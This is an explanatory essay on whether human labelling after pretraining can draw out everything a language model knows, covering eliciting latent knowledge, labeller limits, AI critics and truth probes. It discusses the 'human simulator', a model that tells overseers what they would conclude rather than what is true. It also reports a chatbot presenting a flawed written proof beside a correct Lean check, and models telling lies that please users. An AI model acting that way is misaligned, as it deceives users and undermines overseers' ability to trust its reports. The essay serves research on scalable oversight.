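# Can Human Labels Reach What a Model Learned in Pretraining?

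## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting text that nobody has annotated. Developers then train them further on human answers and judgements so that they follow instructions and give useful replies. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about whether this further training can make a model report everything it learned from the text, including things that none of the people supplying the judgements could check.

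### Pretraining, labels and reward models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers break a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. The training program then computes a loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to slightly reduce the loss on the same text. Nobody has to mark the predictions right or wrong, because the text shows which token came next. Over trillions of tokens, the loss keeps falling only if the model learns grammar, then facts, and eventually a good deal about the people and things the text describes.

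A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Faced with a question it may produce four more questions, as an exam paper would. So developers fine-tune it on labels, a label being any human answer, rating or comparison that serves as a training target. In supervised fine-tuning people write good answers and the model trains to predict them, with the same loss as before. For comparisons, a labeller reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better. People cannot read every answer a model will ever produce, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the picks. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

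P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then shifts the main model towards answers with high scores. These scores are based on predictions of what people would prefer, so errors in the reward model can pass into the main model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a current version of the sequence in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It pretrained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. It then trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with reward models suited to each domain. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists. Reward can also come from a program, for example one that runs code and checks whether it works, but the dispute here concerns reward that comes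 from people.

### How much a label can carry

Recording a choice between two answers takes at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. DeepSeek's pretraining text has 33 trillion tokens, or 330 million for each comparison. Tokens are not bits, and a model keeps only part of what its text contains. But even if it kept only a thousandth of a bit per token, a deliberately low assumption, it would hold 33 billion bits, 330,000 times the maximum for the comparisons.

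Labels on this scale can select knowledge a model already has but can hardly supply it. Selecting takes few bits because each bit can halve a set of candidates, so twenty bits can pick one out of about a million. After pretraining, a model can respond to a Spanish sentence in many ways, such as continuing it, replying to it or translating it into English, and a few labels may be enough to select translation. Supplying the Spanish would take far more information, since 100,000 bits spread over 20,000 Spanish words is only five bits a word, about enough to single out one letter of the alphabet.

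Written answers carry more than picks do, and there is some measurement of how much a model needs. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. They then ask how short the program can be if it may use a trained model's parameters θ. The saving is the information that the model contains about the task:

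I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and report upper bounds, because nobody can compute the shortest one. On school mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes adapted models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some of the tasks. That fits the idea of selection, but models fresh out of pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. Far shorter programs reached those scores only after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). The researchers also cite critics who found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a significant amount of fine-tuning. So "hardly supply" is a fair description of a modest set of human judgements, but it is less certain that it describes everything developers now do after pretraining.

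Counting labels is also a crude way to measure what a model takes from them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the loss on each label just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the finished model would pay on the same number of fresh examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n · L_test

Here ℓ_i is the loss on label i, n is the number of labels and L_test is the finished model's average loss. As an invented example, suppose a model guesses blindly on the first 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, with a loss of 1 bit each, then learns to predict them and has a loss of 0.1 bit on each of the other 950. The total loss is 145 bits. The finished model would still have a loss of 100 bits on 1,000 new labels, so it has absorbed 45 bits. Random labels leave this figure near zero, since the loss is as high on the last label as on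 the first. Labels that the model could already predict have little loss and add little to the figure.

Donoway and colleagues use the measure to separate elicitation, which surfaces a capability the model already has, from teaching, which adds a new one. Before fine-tuning, the two cases can look the same, because a model may fail the task whether the capability is latent or absent. Their toy models include cases where one example removes many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, so a small set of labels can change behaviour greatly.

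This arithmetic doesn't determine which candidate the labels select, because the bit count is the same for any two ways of answering that fit every label equally well.

### Knowledge that a model uses but does not state

We can't read a model's beliefs directly from its parameters, so "knows" needs a working definition. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to do its task well, whether or not it states that information when asked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give a more careful version. Strong evidence that a model knows whether Alice is angry would be a feature of its computation that tracks her anger reliably, where this tracking is part of the reason the model achieves a low loss. A feature that correlates with her anger counts only if the model also uses it, for example to predict her curt replies better. They offer this as one of several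 informal signs and do not expect a formal definition before somebody solves the problem.

*Inside-Out* (2025) has a tighter definition for factual questions, which is easier to measure. A model has hidden knowledge if some function of its internal states ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of what it expresses outwardly. The paper's experiments strongly indicated that such knowledge exists. But scoring the rankings requires knowing the right answers, so the method cannot by itself confirm knowledge of things that nobody can check.

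Those are the cases that Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2021 report, had tried to mark off in 2020 with a distinction between accessible and inaccessible information. He used two rules:

- Checking: if people can check a claim for themselves, given other accessible information, the claim is accessible. A single check at some point during training is enough.
- Transfer: if the simplest model that outputs some accessible information also outputs something else, the something else is accessible too.

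Accessible information is the smallest set closed under both rules, meaning that applying either rule to its members yields only other members. All other information is inaccessible. A model that learns to forecast the next day by simulating the physics might transfer to forecasting next month by running the same simulation for longer. Christiano was unsure whether such transfer is reliable and left open whether long-range forecasts are accessible.

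In his examples, what Alice will say is accessible because people can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking probably is not. He draws the same distinction between the figures on a financial statement and the money a person really has, between what a screen shows and whether somebody has compromised the computer, and between a convincing argument and a correct one.

The best way to predict Alice's words may well be a detailed model of her thoughts, so transfer from prediction could give a system nearly everything it needs to answer "what is Alice thinking?" Christiano replied that a "last mile" remains. Predicting speech doesn't require describing thoughts in words, so the simplest predictor of Alice's speech will lack the extra machinery that turns its internal model of her into a readable description. Training has to produce that description somehow, and it is hard to see what the training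 target should be when people can only judge whether the description sounds right.

### A language that nobody can translate

Another of Christiano's examples from 2020 has the same structure but doesn't involve psychology. Suppose people have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no translations between the two and no one who speaks both. Developers pretrain one model on all the text, and it becomes fluent in both languages. It predicts the next Klingon word well, which anyone can check against the text. In some sense it must understand what Klingon expressions mean.

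Suppose someone then asks the model to translate a Klingon sentence. It offers two English versions, one with "great success" where the other has "minor success", and an English-speaking labeller has to pick one. She can tell which reads better as English but not which is right, and her pick still trains the reward model. The next Klingon word is accessible information, but the meaning of the sentence seems not to be, even if the model uses that meaning in every prediction.

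When a Klingon expression has no English counterpart, a good answer can explain it instead of translating it neatly. A model doing its best might reply that the word names a small animal, familiar to most Klingon speakers and probably something like a frog, and add that it is unsure. Christiano knew of methods for translating without matched texts, but he objected that they are specific to translation and, as far as he knew, could not lead a model to explain a difficult phrase or describe its own uncertainty.

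If a contractor cannot grade Spanish, the developer can hire one who can, and the same goes for chemistry or tax law. This works because most of what a language model knows came from people who wrote it down, and such people are often still available. It stops working when nobody has the knowledge, as the Klingon example assumes. Christiano expected this to happen in practice as developers train models that search over plans or write code and learn from what works, because such models can reach conclusions that no human reached first. A model might confidently predict that a business plan will make money, based on a mass of weak evidence that nobody could assemble by hand. No expert could confirm the prediction before the business owner spends the money.

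### What it would mean for labels to cover the knowledge

People who ask whether labels can cover what a model learned may have any of three things in mind, and the answers can differ.

The weakest is that the model reproduces the labellers' answers on new questions of the same kind. Developers can test this directly by training on some of the labels and comparing the model's answers with the rest. In the Klingon case, the model would produce the translations the English speaker would have picked, but most of those could be wrong.

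A stronger sense is that the model answers correctly on questions the labellers can't check. It would choose "minor success" when the sentence means that, even if the labeller finds another reading more natural. This can conflict with reproducing her answers, because a model that copies her perfectly also copies her mistakes.

The most demanding sense requires that everything the model uses be stated. Correct answers to every question people ask would fall short of this, because there may be things they don't know to ask about. Christiano and colleagues deliberately set a less demanding goal, which they call narrow elicitation. It covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation. If a model predicts flu outbreaks using viruses while its overseers believe in miasma (bad air), narrow elicitation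 does not require it to explain viruses to them. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. Narrow elicitation still requires much more than reproducing the labellers' answers, and we cannot tell from a held-out set of their labels whether it has succeeded.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about how training on labels generalises. Labels on easy questions fit two kinds of model equally well. One states what it represents as true, and the other, known as a human simulator, states what the labeller would conclude. Their answers differ only on questions that the labeller gets wrong. If training tends to find the truthful model, a modest set of labels on easy questions might be enough. If it tends to find the simulator, more labels of the same kind will not help. The remaining options are then to change the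 training target or to improve the labeller's judgement, for instance with AI assistance such as debate or amplification.

That assumes the labels are correct. When the labeller and the model disagree and the labeller is wrong, a truthful answer raises the loss, and training pushes the model away from it. The damage depends on how common the errors are and whether they follow a pattern. Scattered errors may average out, but a model can learn an error that every labeller shares. Researchers disagree on whether a model's existing knowledge can outweigh such labels, and on what happens as the gap between model and labeller grows.

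Another question is whether the knowledge can be put in human terms at all. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explanatory post on Christiano's idea, gives the example of Alice, who is coughing because of exotic nanobots that are in the AI's model of the world but not in the human's. Asked for the cause, the AI may give the answer a human would reach from the same observations, which is that Alice is sick. It might instead answer that she is sick from something it cannot fully explain and that ordinary diagnosis will miss. That answer is more useful, but it still leaves out part of what the AI relies on. Some unfamiliar concepts lose little in paraphrase, such as a Klingon word for a frog-like animal, but it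 is unclear how much of what a capable model learns is like that.

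## How far models exceed the people who label their answers

A labeller can often give a good label for a question she couldn't have answered. Finding two primes whose product is 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Training on human judgements relies on this difference between checking and answering. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that people typically find it faster and easier to evaluate an AI's output than to write ideal output. So a model can be much better than its labellers at answering without making the labels worse, as long as its answers stay easy to check.

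A labeller can fail to judge an answer correctly because she lacks the knowledge, or because she has the knowledge but not the time. Even with both, she may make errors predictable enough for a model to learn. The answer may also depend on weak evidence spread over more documents than anyone could read. Researchers have measured this last problem much less than the other three.

### Missing knowledge

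Researchers usually measure gaps in labelers' knowledge with GPQA, 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had a doctorate in the question's field, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would score 25%. The best GPT-4 system that Rein and colleagues tested scored 39%. By late 2025, developers were reporting scores above 90% on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Diamond keeps questions on which the experts agreed, so the 65% is not a fair comparison, but the models had clearly passed the non-experts.

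If a non-expert rewarded whichever GPQA answer she believed, she would reward a wrong one on about two questions in three. This is only a rough guide to labelling, because GPQA tests answering questions rather than judging answers. Seeing a worked solution might help her judge more accurately, or it might mislead her.

Experts wrote GPQA's answer key, so a developer could hire similar experts to label its questions. Even model results that look new can draw on human work. In August 2026, Scientific American reported on a paper from OpenAI's model Astra. Experts said two of its most exciting results used ideas from the recent mathematical literature without properly citing them.

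Hiring experts helps less when the knowledge required is very specific. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python, but some didn't know the code libraries they had to review.

### Missing time

Those contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review one piece of code, which was usually short. At that rate, 100,000 reviews would take about 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Even so, when McAleese and colleagues looked into why the contractors missed bugs that models caught, they put short review times first, ahead of missing knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

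Models that reason at length before answering give labellers much more to read. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), annotators read such reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be misaligned. Those without training examples were right 78% of the time, but their F1 score was only 0.57. F1 combines the share of a person's flags that are correct with the share of real cases that she flags, so it can be low even when most of her verdicts are right. A second group received labelled examples to learn from and did worse. One annotator estimated that studying 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours.

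The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point in June 2025 about training models on long proofs. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports.

Some researchers now use models to read and label data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of conversations between people and chatbots, found that people could often review a single transcript thoroughly only with AI help. The researchers supervised two AI annotators, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which disagreed on only 6% of cases under the method they chose. But agreement is weaker evidence of good labels than measured accuracy would be, because two models can make the same mistake.

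### Errors that follow a pattern

People who evaluated chatbot answers for *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A model can give a wrong answer that has all three, and training it on such judgements can make its wrong answers more convincing.

People also make consistent errors in dull, objective work. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 human annotations of machine-learning papers, with help from a model, and found 26% still wrong after quality assurance. A substantial portion of the errors were the same mistake, recording human-written annotations as model-generated. The annotators had overlooked details in a task that required no rare knowledge.

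*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people corrected an AI's readings of emissions tables. The annotators tended slightly to under-report the AI's mistakes, which saved them work. Those with more favorable attitudes to AI left more errors uncorrected. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens had no effect on how annotators handled the next seven, so early mistakes did not make them more careful.

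### AI critics as labelling aids

A developer can give the labeller a second model that points out problems. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a critic, CriticGPT, in 2024. They needed to reward good criticism even though contractors might not recognise it, so they asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record what they had done. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the bugs were on record, it was easy to check whether a critique mentioned them, even when they could be hard to find. The researchers then trained the critic on these rankings, using a reward model and reinforcement learning.

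CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write critiques both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing alone. The contractors had chosen bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which should have made the test harder for models.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a labeller had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again using its critique, and in 24% of those cases the reviewers found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low. The difference overstates the critiques' help somewhat, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which may already have been worse.

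The critics also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims included more real bugs and more false ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the improved labels would write better code. They also warned that critics could introduce their own consistent biases.

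More recent critics can review whole research papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and submitted them to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, which suggests that a labeller gains a lot from using critics that miss different errors. All seven errors that no system caught were places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how many somebody would have to read to find the 93 real errors.

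*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One said an AI had raised a major issue that no human reviewer had mentioned. Another found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought the human ones made points that can only come from years of experience.

A critic helps only if the labeller can tell when it is wrong and acts on that. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this by planting errors in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos and asking experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. This is a serious problem for training, because the reward model learns from the ratings and not from doubts that the ratings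 don't reflect.

AI help doesn't always improve the result, either. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), AI assistance did not raise experts' average F1 score when they marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. One expert sometimes checked only the places the AI had highlighted. The form of the help may matter a good deal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people on choosing the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional explanation of the AI's recommendation.

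### Mathematics with and without a cheap check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the results without one could contain errors.

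If the Lean version of a theorem matches what the mathematicians meant, a labeller who has never studied number theory can run the check and correctly mark the theorem as proved. Without Lean, she would need a specialist, even though the problem may be no harder. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof.

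Mowshowitz argues that the model must be fairly good at verifying its own work, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they have found few. Three withdrawals out of 722 puts the error rate at 0.4% at least, but it could rise because specialists need time to read the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, one of which had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

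Some of the papers are too hard to understand for that kind of reading. A mathematician in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Later that October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI was withholding it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

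Even a Lean check covers less than it may seem to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof. The theorem concerns the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and states that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The false proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That cannot be right, because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the argument in Lean, and the chatbot returned a correct proof that used the correct factors. The file compiled, but the written argument was still wrong. A labeller who approved the argument because the file compiled would have rewarded a mistake.

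Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI had published a month earlier. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. The group does not claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution. But an expert still has to judge whether an explanation is sound, even though labeling a theorem as true now takes very little work. No formal check can establish that a result is new or important.

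### Weak evidence spread over many documents

The studies above provide little evidence about judgements that no single passage supports. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and did not investigate bugs that spread over many lines. Each error in Litvak's study was in a single paper.

Some arithmetic shows why this kind of judgement is hard to check. Suppose the model in Christiano's business-plan example reads 200 documents, and each is 1.05 times as likely to exist if the plan will succeed as if it will fail. Starting from even odds, one document raises the probability of success to 51.2%, a change that a reader would hardly notice. If the documents are independent, the odds after all 200 are

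1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000 to 1

If instead all 200 documents repeat a single rumour, the odds stay at 1.05 to 1. A labeller could read any ten of them carefully and still not know whether to believe the model. She would have to check the weight of each document and how much the documents depend on one another, which a summary leaves out.

A judgement can sometimes be checked later, since the business eventually makes money or doesn't. Every result in this section relies on judgements that can be checked, because experimenters can count missed errors only where they planted them, hold an answer key or can establish the truth later. The figures therefore measure labellers' accuracy on questions somebody can settle, and any estimate of their accuracy on other questions is an extrapolation.

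### Whether labelling still works

Labellers can probably judge most of what people now ask of models. They can tell whether an email has the right tone or a summary matches a short article, and they can run a small program. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, takes a similar view of overseeing current models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He argues that when a person can read a transcript and see directly whether something is wrong, developers have ground truth, so they can fix the problem and check again. They lose this with a system smarter than its overseers, because it may do things too complex for the overseers to understand, with flaws too subtle for them to catch.

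When asked whether developers had met this problem yet, he answered "no, not really". Some transcripts are long enough that a model's help in reading them is very useful, but he thinks this is because the transcripts record a lot of work, not because any of it is beyond human understanding.

McAleese and colleagues had written a year earlier that models were already past the point where typical people could consistently evaluate them without help. That claim is about what contractors catch in practice, so it is compatible with Hubinger's, which is about what people can understand in principle. Most of the measured failures fit his description, since more time, a specialist or a second model would have fixed many of them. The mathematics of October 2026 is harder to fit, because specialists who read some of the papers could not follow them. Hubinger was writing mainly about misbehaviour, though,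 which may be easier to spot than a false step in a long proof. It is not yet clear whether the ideas are beyond the specialists or the papers are just badly written.

Hubinger does expect the harder problem to arrive. He argues that developers will then need oversight methods that keep working as models improve, and that they won't be able to test those methods against ground truth on questions people cannot settle.

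## The case that labels need only point at knowledge already present

Some researchers hope that developers will never need ground truth on questions people cannot settle. If a model already learned the answers in pretraining, labels on questions people can settle may be enough to train it to output those answers.

### The naive training strategy

Christiano described the simplest version of this idea in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). A developer trains one AI to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice just wired $1,000 to somebody's account. For the second task, the developer picks questions that people can answer reliably and fine-tunes the AI on their answers. Christiano calls this the naive training strategy.

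He wants the AI to answer questions with the same knowledge it uses to make money. If it buys a share because it expects a merger announcement, it should mention the merger. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that the companies' executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention the talks too. He is asking the AI only to say what it believes about the world, not to explain its decisions.

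This might work because an AI could naturally learn to answer honestly if there is a simple way to translate its picture of the world into plain language. But a human simulator would also fit the training answers, so Christiano had mostly avoided the strategy. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, his impression was that "a large fraction of optimists" expected some strategy to get sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly. This hope that some version will work is weaker than confidence in the naive one.

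### The argument in premises

The optimists' case depends on three premises:

1. Pretraining has already formed the concept that the labels refer to.
2. Fine-tuning mostly selects among features the model already has.
3. "Answer truthfully" is a simple selection, at least as simple as anything else that fits the labels.

If all three hold, labels on easy questions suffice.

The Klingon example shows why someone might believe that labels need only point at knowledge the model already has. The model already uses the meaning of each sentence, so it only has to learn to express that meaning in English. If a few people knew the Klingon for everyday objects, their labels might teach the model to do this, and it would then be able to translate sentences that nobody else could. Learning to say what a particular labeller would say is harder because it also requires facts about her gaps and misreadings,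 but the difference is smaller if the model has already learned to predict people for other reasons.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument about human values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He observed that networks trained only to predict often have a single neuron or direction (a weighted combination of internal activations) that responds to trees. He argued that this happens because "tree" summarises whatever about a mass of atoms matters to things far away, so any efficient predictor will use it. He thought there was maybe a 70% chance that human values would get a similarly simple representation. If so, a model later trained on human feedback could score well by using that representation directly.

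Wentworth gave one of the clearest statements of the argument, but he expected the approach to fail in practice. He put the chance of this last step working at 10–20%, even if the representation exists, and the chance of the whole path working at about 10%. His main concern was that data on what people want is always a proxy for what they want, and training may lead the model to learn the proxy instead.

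### Whether pretraining forms a concept of truth

Researchers look for a concept of truth in a model with probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input and predict, for example, whether a statement is true. If a linear probe succeeds, true and false statements differ along a direction in that internal state.

The evidence that this direction is robust is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. That is encouraging for the optimists, whose claim is mainly about future models. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested ten models from four families on four sets of questions, including one built around common misconceptions, and concluded that their representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. If so, a probe or a fine-tuned model could fail on a question that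 looks unfamiliar, even if it handles the same fact well elsewhere.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have many truth directions, some covering a single domain and others covering many, which would explain why some probes transfer well and others fail badly. In its experiments, domain-general directions were good for detecting falsehoods but poor for changing what the model said, which domain-specific directions did better. One explanation the paper considers is that a general direction is just a blend of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output.

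This is a problem for the optimists' case, because latent knowledge is supposed to be something the model uses. A general truth direction that a probe can read but the model doesn't use would be a poor target for labels to select. The paper also found that post-training changes the geometry substantially, separating lies told to please the user from other kinds of falsehood. A developer therefore can't assume that the concept stays the same after pretraining.

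### Whether fine-tuning mostly selects

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of this premise, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer them to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

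*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, also from 2023, reported strong performance without fine-tuning, using only examples in the prompt. If a model can follow instructions after reading a few examples, with its parameters unchanged, it must already have had that ability.

*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that the LIMA results were unusually thin, with no benchmark tests. This is a serious gap for the question of latent knowledge, because the crowd workers' preferences show only that people liked the answers, and people can like wrong answers, as the previous section described. One small result in the LIMA paper is also less encouraging. The training set included 13 prompts with some toxicity or malice, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit and so harder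 to recognise.

More recent work does use benchmarks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on school mathematics from below 30% to 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph. They also compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after pretraining. The best accuracy they could reach by any method was 1.1% from random parameters and 67.6% from the pretrained model. This difference would be hard to explain if the adaptation itself supplied the mathematics.

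However, further gains soon required much longer programs. A program about 275 times as long raised the larger model only to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better. The count of 4,358 bits also leaves out the search that found the program. The researchers tried many programs and kept the best by scoring them against correct answers, which nobody could do on questions that people cannot check.

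Researchers also disagree about what should count as selection. In a 2025 study, Chen and others retrained only a model's last layer and found that this was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks. They took this as evidence that reasoning requires more than superficial adaptation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the last layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and that knowledge can be present without being readable by a linear function. I think this reply successfully defends the hypothesis. But it makes the hypothesis less useful for finding the truthful answers, because there are far more nonlinear functions than linear ones to choose from.

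Fast early progress in fine-tuning is weak evidence too. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model often has to learn both a format, such as beginning with "The answer is", and the ability to fill it in correctly. It picks up the format quickly, so the loss can fall steeply before the model gets any better at the task. They recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### Selecting a truthful character

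Fine-tuning may select something like a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Joshi and colleagues made a similar argument about honesty in 2024, as described in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026). They argued that models group truthful and untruthful personas from their pretraining data, and that this helps explain how truthful behaviour carries over between contexts.

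This would make "answer truthfully" a simple selection. A careful doctor and a careful historian write differently, but both try to get things right, and a few labels on medical questions might select the trait they share. But honest characters in human text know roughly what people know. An honest Victorian doctor who believes in miasma will sincerely give the wrong cause of an epidemic. So selecting honesty doesn't guarantee that the model will use everything it has learned, unless it also learns to play an honest character who knows more than the people in its training text.

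### How few labels a selection could take

Suppose a pretrained model contains 1,000 candidate readouts, each a way of turning its internal state into a yes or a no, and exactly one of them reports what the model represents as true. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A correct label on a question that divides the candidates evenly supplies 1 bit, so about ten such labels would be enough.

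Now suppose 20% of the labels are wrong at random. Each label then supplies

1 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.28 bits

so roughly 10 / 0.28 ≈ 36 labels could suffice in principle.

With 36 labels, success is likely but not reliable. The truthful readout will match about 29 of them. If each of the other 999 readouts agrees with the truthful one on a random half of the questions, a typical one will match 18 labels, but a few will come close to 29 by luck. Choosing the readout with the most matches picks the truthful one about two times in three. With 100 labels, it does so more than 99 times in 100. The number of candidates matters little, since even a million would take only about 72 labels.

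This result assumes that the errors are random. If the wrong labels all come from one mistaken belief that the labellers share, a readout that reproduces that belief matches all 36 labels, while the truthful one matches 29. Adding labels then makes choosing the wrong readout more certain. Even perfect labels cannot separate two readouts that agree on every question in the training set.

Wentworth's version of the argument relies on noise in the data. He hoped for data good enough to point the system at the right concept, but so noisy that the system couldn't do better by modelling how people had produced the data. He added that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions.

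The arithmetic also assumes that one readout covers every subject, but if the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is right, there may be many. With a separate readout for each of 20 subjects, the same calculation gives about 720 labels, which is still a small number. But the labels would have to cover all 20 subjects, and people couldn't label a subject in which nobody can check an answer.

### Whether easy questions carry over to hard ones

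Researchers have tested the conclusion more directly by training models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that this works almost as well as training on the hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. They split each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The benefit of training was greatest at adjacent levels and shrank as the gap grew. Across large gaps, training sometimes left a model worse than it had been before.

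This is a reason not to assume that easy labels always suffice, but it is an imperfect test of the naive strategy. The hardest questions are defined as those that most models get wrong, and a model may get them wrong because it doesn't know the answers. The naive strategy is about questions that are hard for people but that the model could answer. Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for models. So a set of questions that people find easy may already cover a wide range of difficulty for the model, which would support the optimists' case.

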